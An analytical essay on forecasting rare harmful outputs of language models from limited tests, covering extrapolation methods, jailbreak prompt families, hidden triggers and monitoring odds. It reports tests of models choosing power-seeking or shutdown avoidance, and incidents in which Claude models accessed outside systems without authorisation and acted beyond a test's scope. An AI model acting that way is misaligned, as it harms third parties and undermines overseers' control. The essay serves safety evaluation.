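A tester who samples one answer to each of n random queries and sees no failures can conclude with 95% confidence only that the average failure rate is below about 3/n, the same bound as for n repeated draws from one query. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁴, which still allows 300 failures in a million queries. The tester would need about 3 billion trials without a failure to show with the same confidence that a billion queries would produce fewer than one failure on average.

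Even this bound depends on the test queries being a random sample of what users will send and on the judge catching every failure. If the judge catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6 × 10⁻⁴. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that so many people use these models that events almost impossible to observe in testing will happen fairly often after release.

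Counting failures also hides how likely each query is to fail. A query with a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer will usually produce a refusal, and so will one with a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each test query's elicitation probability and use the highest ones to forecast what a larger set of queries will contain.

### Three measures of risk

Let p₁, …, pₙ be the elicitation probabilities of the n queries that users send. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

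- Worst-query risk is the largest of these probabilities.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold τ, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ).

These measures can differ enormously. If each of 100,000 queries has a 10⁻⁵ probability of eliciting the behaviour, the worst-query risk is only 10⁻⁵ and no query exceeds the threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Jones and colleagues found in their data that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to elicit the behaviour. Fixing every query that regularly fails would not reduce this kind of risk.

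### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Let Q(n) be the threshold such that one query in n has a higher elicitation probability. Q(n) is roughly the worst-query risk for n queries. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough estimate of Q(1,000), but estimating Q(100,000) requires extrapolation.

The Gumbel-tail method first converts each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. It then assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls along a straight line:

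log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in n scores above the level we want, so the left side is −log n, and

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper prints this last equation with −b in place of b. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give it with the correct sign. Converting back to probabilities gives

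−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Since a is negative, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log Q by the same factor below one. If the top 1% of queries have probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴, then −log Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 6.1 and then 4.1, so the forecast for the top 0.001% is e^(−4.1), or about 0.017. With the sign as printed, the formula would give 0.996 for the top 0.001% and wouldn't reproduce the 10⁻⁶ used as input.

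The same line gives the behaviour frequency. In this example, Q reaches 50% when n is about 2.4 billion, so about one query in 2.4 billion would elicit the behaviour more often than not. To estimate aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw at random from the measured probabilities, and use the line to supply probabilities for the rarest queries.

This is a version of the elicitation hypothesis, but how fast the probability rises matters as well as how high it is. Suppose a second behaviour has probabilities of 10⁻⁵ for the top 1% of queries and 10⁻⁴ for the top 0.1%. It is ten times as likely as the first behaviour for the top 1% and equally likely for the top 0.1%, but its forecast probability for the top 0.001% is only 0.0028, about a sixth of the first behaviour's.

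It is less clear why the line should be straight. In extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the largest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns, and a straight line corresponds to the one called Gumbel. To explain why this pattern should apply, Jones and colleagues compare trying more queries to training a model for longer, which lowers its average prediction error along a power law. This is only an analogy, so the main support for the method is its results.

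### How accurate the forecasts were

The misuse tests covered information about 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers removed any that contained the key word of the answer. They measured elicitation probabilities in two Claude models and their base models. They then repeatedly split the queries into a small test set of 100 to 1,000 and a larger set of 10,000 to 90,000 that represented deployment.

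They also tested whether the instruction-tuned Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose misaligned actions. It answered 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under about 100,000 system prompts that assigned it ordinary jobs in fields such as sales and medicine. In this test, the elicitation probability was the model's chance of choosing the misaligned option under a given system prompt.

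The table compares the Gumbel-tail method with the log-normal method, a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, one exact harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, one exact harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
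| Worst system prompt, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Frequency of system prompts that make the misaligned choice likelier | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The baseline relies on typical queries, while the Gumbel-tail method uses only the riskiest ones. A behaviour's average likelihood is therefore a poor guide to how easily many attempts will elicit it. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the baseline's error on the worst harmful query by only 0.08, compared with 0.68 for the Gumbel-tail method.

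When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Across all settings, the figure was 72%. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Overestimates are safer, but about a third of the method's forecasts would still have been falsely reassuring.

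Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence or key word. Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that comes closer to what a developer cares about. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and measured the share that contained the key word. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability in the test set as the forecast would have given an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3.

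In some of these cases, no test query had a probability above 50% but a query in the larger set did. The forecast predicted this in 75% of those cases. Jones and colleagues don't report how often it gives a false alarm, which a developer would also want to know.

None of the experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would take six, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

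### Few points and bent lines

A line fitted to only ten scores is sensitive to random variation in them. In the worked example, if random variation had put the top 0.1% at 2 × 10⁻⁴ or 5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for the top 0.001% would have been 3.9% or 0.6% instead of 1.7%. When Jones and colleagues averaged their forecasts of the key word's frequency over many random test sets, the error halved, which means that much of the error came from which queries happened to be in the test.

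Schwarzer and Niekum separate this noise from errors that depend on the model. They show that the noise usually pushes forecasts upwards when the line uses ten points. The fit uses 1/(M + 1) as the share of queries that would exceed the highest of M scores. On a logarithmic scale, the true share is smaller on average by a factor of about 1.8, but for the tenth-highest score the difference is only about 5%. The line therefore climbs too fast, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low.

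The tail may also be curved. The forecast will be too low if the highest scores grow faster than a straight line as queries become rarer, and too high if they level off. Scores that follow a normal distribution level off in this way, so the method would tend to overestimate in that case.

### Kinds of query missing from the test

A more serious problem arises when users send a kind of query that the test didn't include. If one query in a hundred million reliably gets past a model's safety training, a test of a million queries will probably contain none, while ten billion queries from users will contain about a hundred. The test queries may hold no information about the missing kind, as in the extreme case of a hidden trigger, and then no method of extrapolation can help.

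Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, must keep a password secret. Most of the prompts that try to extract it come from four families of ordinary jailbreak templates, but 0.32% come from GCG, the search program that optimises prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no GCG prompts, while a deployment set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. The forecasts were usually too low, as Schwarzer and Niekum intended.

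The method also failed on prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

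The contrast with Jones and colleagues' results probably comes from the queries. Jones and colleagues used one set of instructions to generate all the queries about a substance, so the larger set contained more queries of the same kind. Real users send many kinds of prompt, and the rarest kinds may be the most dangerous. Offensive first words are a narrow test, though, and all the prompts came from one collection.

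Forecasts get worse still if the mix of queries changes after the test. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the password test sets only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment sets from the other families, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8, so the typical error about doubled. They also prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of distance but have arbitrarily different worst cases, given enough queries. A developer therefore can't rule out this problem by checking that the test queries look like real use on average.

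Their own solution is to fine-tune the model so that forecasts from small test sets match its worst results on larger ones. In the password game, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, but it also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the training mostly made the model safer. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, which reduces the typical error by less than half. Training either version needs a large set of scored queries, so the method saves effort only if the developer will make many forecasts of the same kind.

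### New wordings of old requests

Angell and colleagues replaced the exact-sentence probabilities with their importance-sampling estimates of any harmful answer. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a probability of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if one test query in 2,000 has a probability above 10% of eliciting the behaviour, there is a 92% chance that 5,000 new queries will include at least one such query.

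They tested this on the 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests they had collected from Grok-3, using a random 30% to estimate F and the other 70% as new queries. The predictions matched the results well. But the new set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and nearly all of its "unseen queries" were new wordings of requests that the test set already covered. Each request had 25 rewordings, so the chance that all of them landed in the new set was about one in 7,500.

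Angell and colleagues introduce their approach through extreme value theory, but they use the measured shares directly and don't extrapolate. If no test query has a probability above 30%, their formula gives a zero chance that any user query will exceed 30%, however many queries users send. The result shows that one can use a sample of wordings to forecast responses to other wordings of the same requests, but it doesn't show that this works for new requests or for wordings much rarer than those in the test.

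### Ordinary use and deliberate search

Forecasts of failures in ordinary use should be based on a sample of the queries people actually send, and aggregate risk is usually the most relevant measure. Forecasts of failures under attack need different queries, and worst-query risk matters more because an attacker needs only one query that works and can then reuse it.

A query that always elicits the behaviour, but that ordinary users send once in a trillion queries, adds 10⁻¹² to the average failure rate. If somebody finds it and people send it 1,000 times a day, out of a billion daily queries, it adds 10⁻⁶, a million times as much, even though neither the model nor its elicitation probability for any query has changed.

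Jones and colleagues' misuse tests fall between the two cases. Their simulated attackers try to get harmful information but don't learn from failed attempts. A real attacker would notice which wordings came closest and try more like them, so the queries would no longer be independent draws from a fixed source. Jones and colleagues mention this limitation but didn't test adaptive attackers.

They also tested whether their forecasts could help a tester decide how to spend a fixed search budget, either by having one model write many queries or by having a more expensive model write fewer. The forecast picked the option that would find the query with the higher elicitation probability 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecast was right 79% of the time. The forecasts are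 useful, but not accurate enough to rely on for a single important decision.

Directly optimising prompts finds failures that random sampling misses, but doesn't show how often they would happen. It may find a failure so rare that no user would encounter it, or miss a common one because the search covered the wrong kind of prompt. Anthropic gives a similar warning about the failure rates in its own model audits. Its auditors were looking for interesting failures and often tailored scenarios to particular models, so a difference in rates between two models may only mean that the auditors hadn't found the right scenario for one of them.

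### How risk reports use these rates

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls unknown severe misalignment "very unlikely" if it would appear in many contexts. For misalignment confined to particular contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists among its limitations that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. This difference makes sense statistically, because a test on varied queries that finds no failures is strong evidence against a behaviour that would appear in most of them, but weak evidence against one that appears in one context in a million.

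The report argues in part that a model that tried to cause harm would probably try many times, giving monitoring many chances to catch it. If monitoring had an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, it would have a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30. This helps only if the developer can undo the damage from the attempts that monitoring missed. Anthropic treats irreversible harms separately, and for those the relevant figure may be the 10% chance of catching the first attempt. The chances of catching each attempt may also not be independent, because whatever hides one attempt from the monitor could hide the others.

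The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They did not think the report was enough to confidently rule out misalignment. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. If the risk is low because the models have limited capabilities, a low rate of harm from today's models is weak evidence about how much harm stronger models would cause, even if those models are no more inclined to misbehave.

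Anthropic has also published counts from real incidents, which show how much a rate depends on its denominator. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of about one case per 47,000. It found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe, which makes the rate about one case per 120 million.

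The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, mostly because the larger scan included many transcripts in which nothing similar could have happened. Neither rate is an estimate for ordinary users, since the transcripts were mostly from tests and training, and the models ran without the security safeguards of released versions. The larger scan may also have missed cases. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review, so the result depends on how reliable both stages were.

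The rate was far higher in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted beyond the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, although with so few runs the true rate for this test could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. Running the test ten times would have given about a 90% chance of seeing such behaviour. It would almost certainly have seemed negligible in a random sample of the 481 million transcripts.
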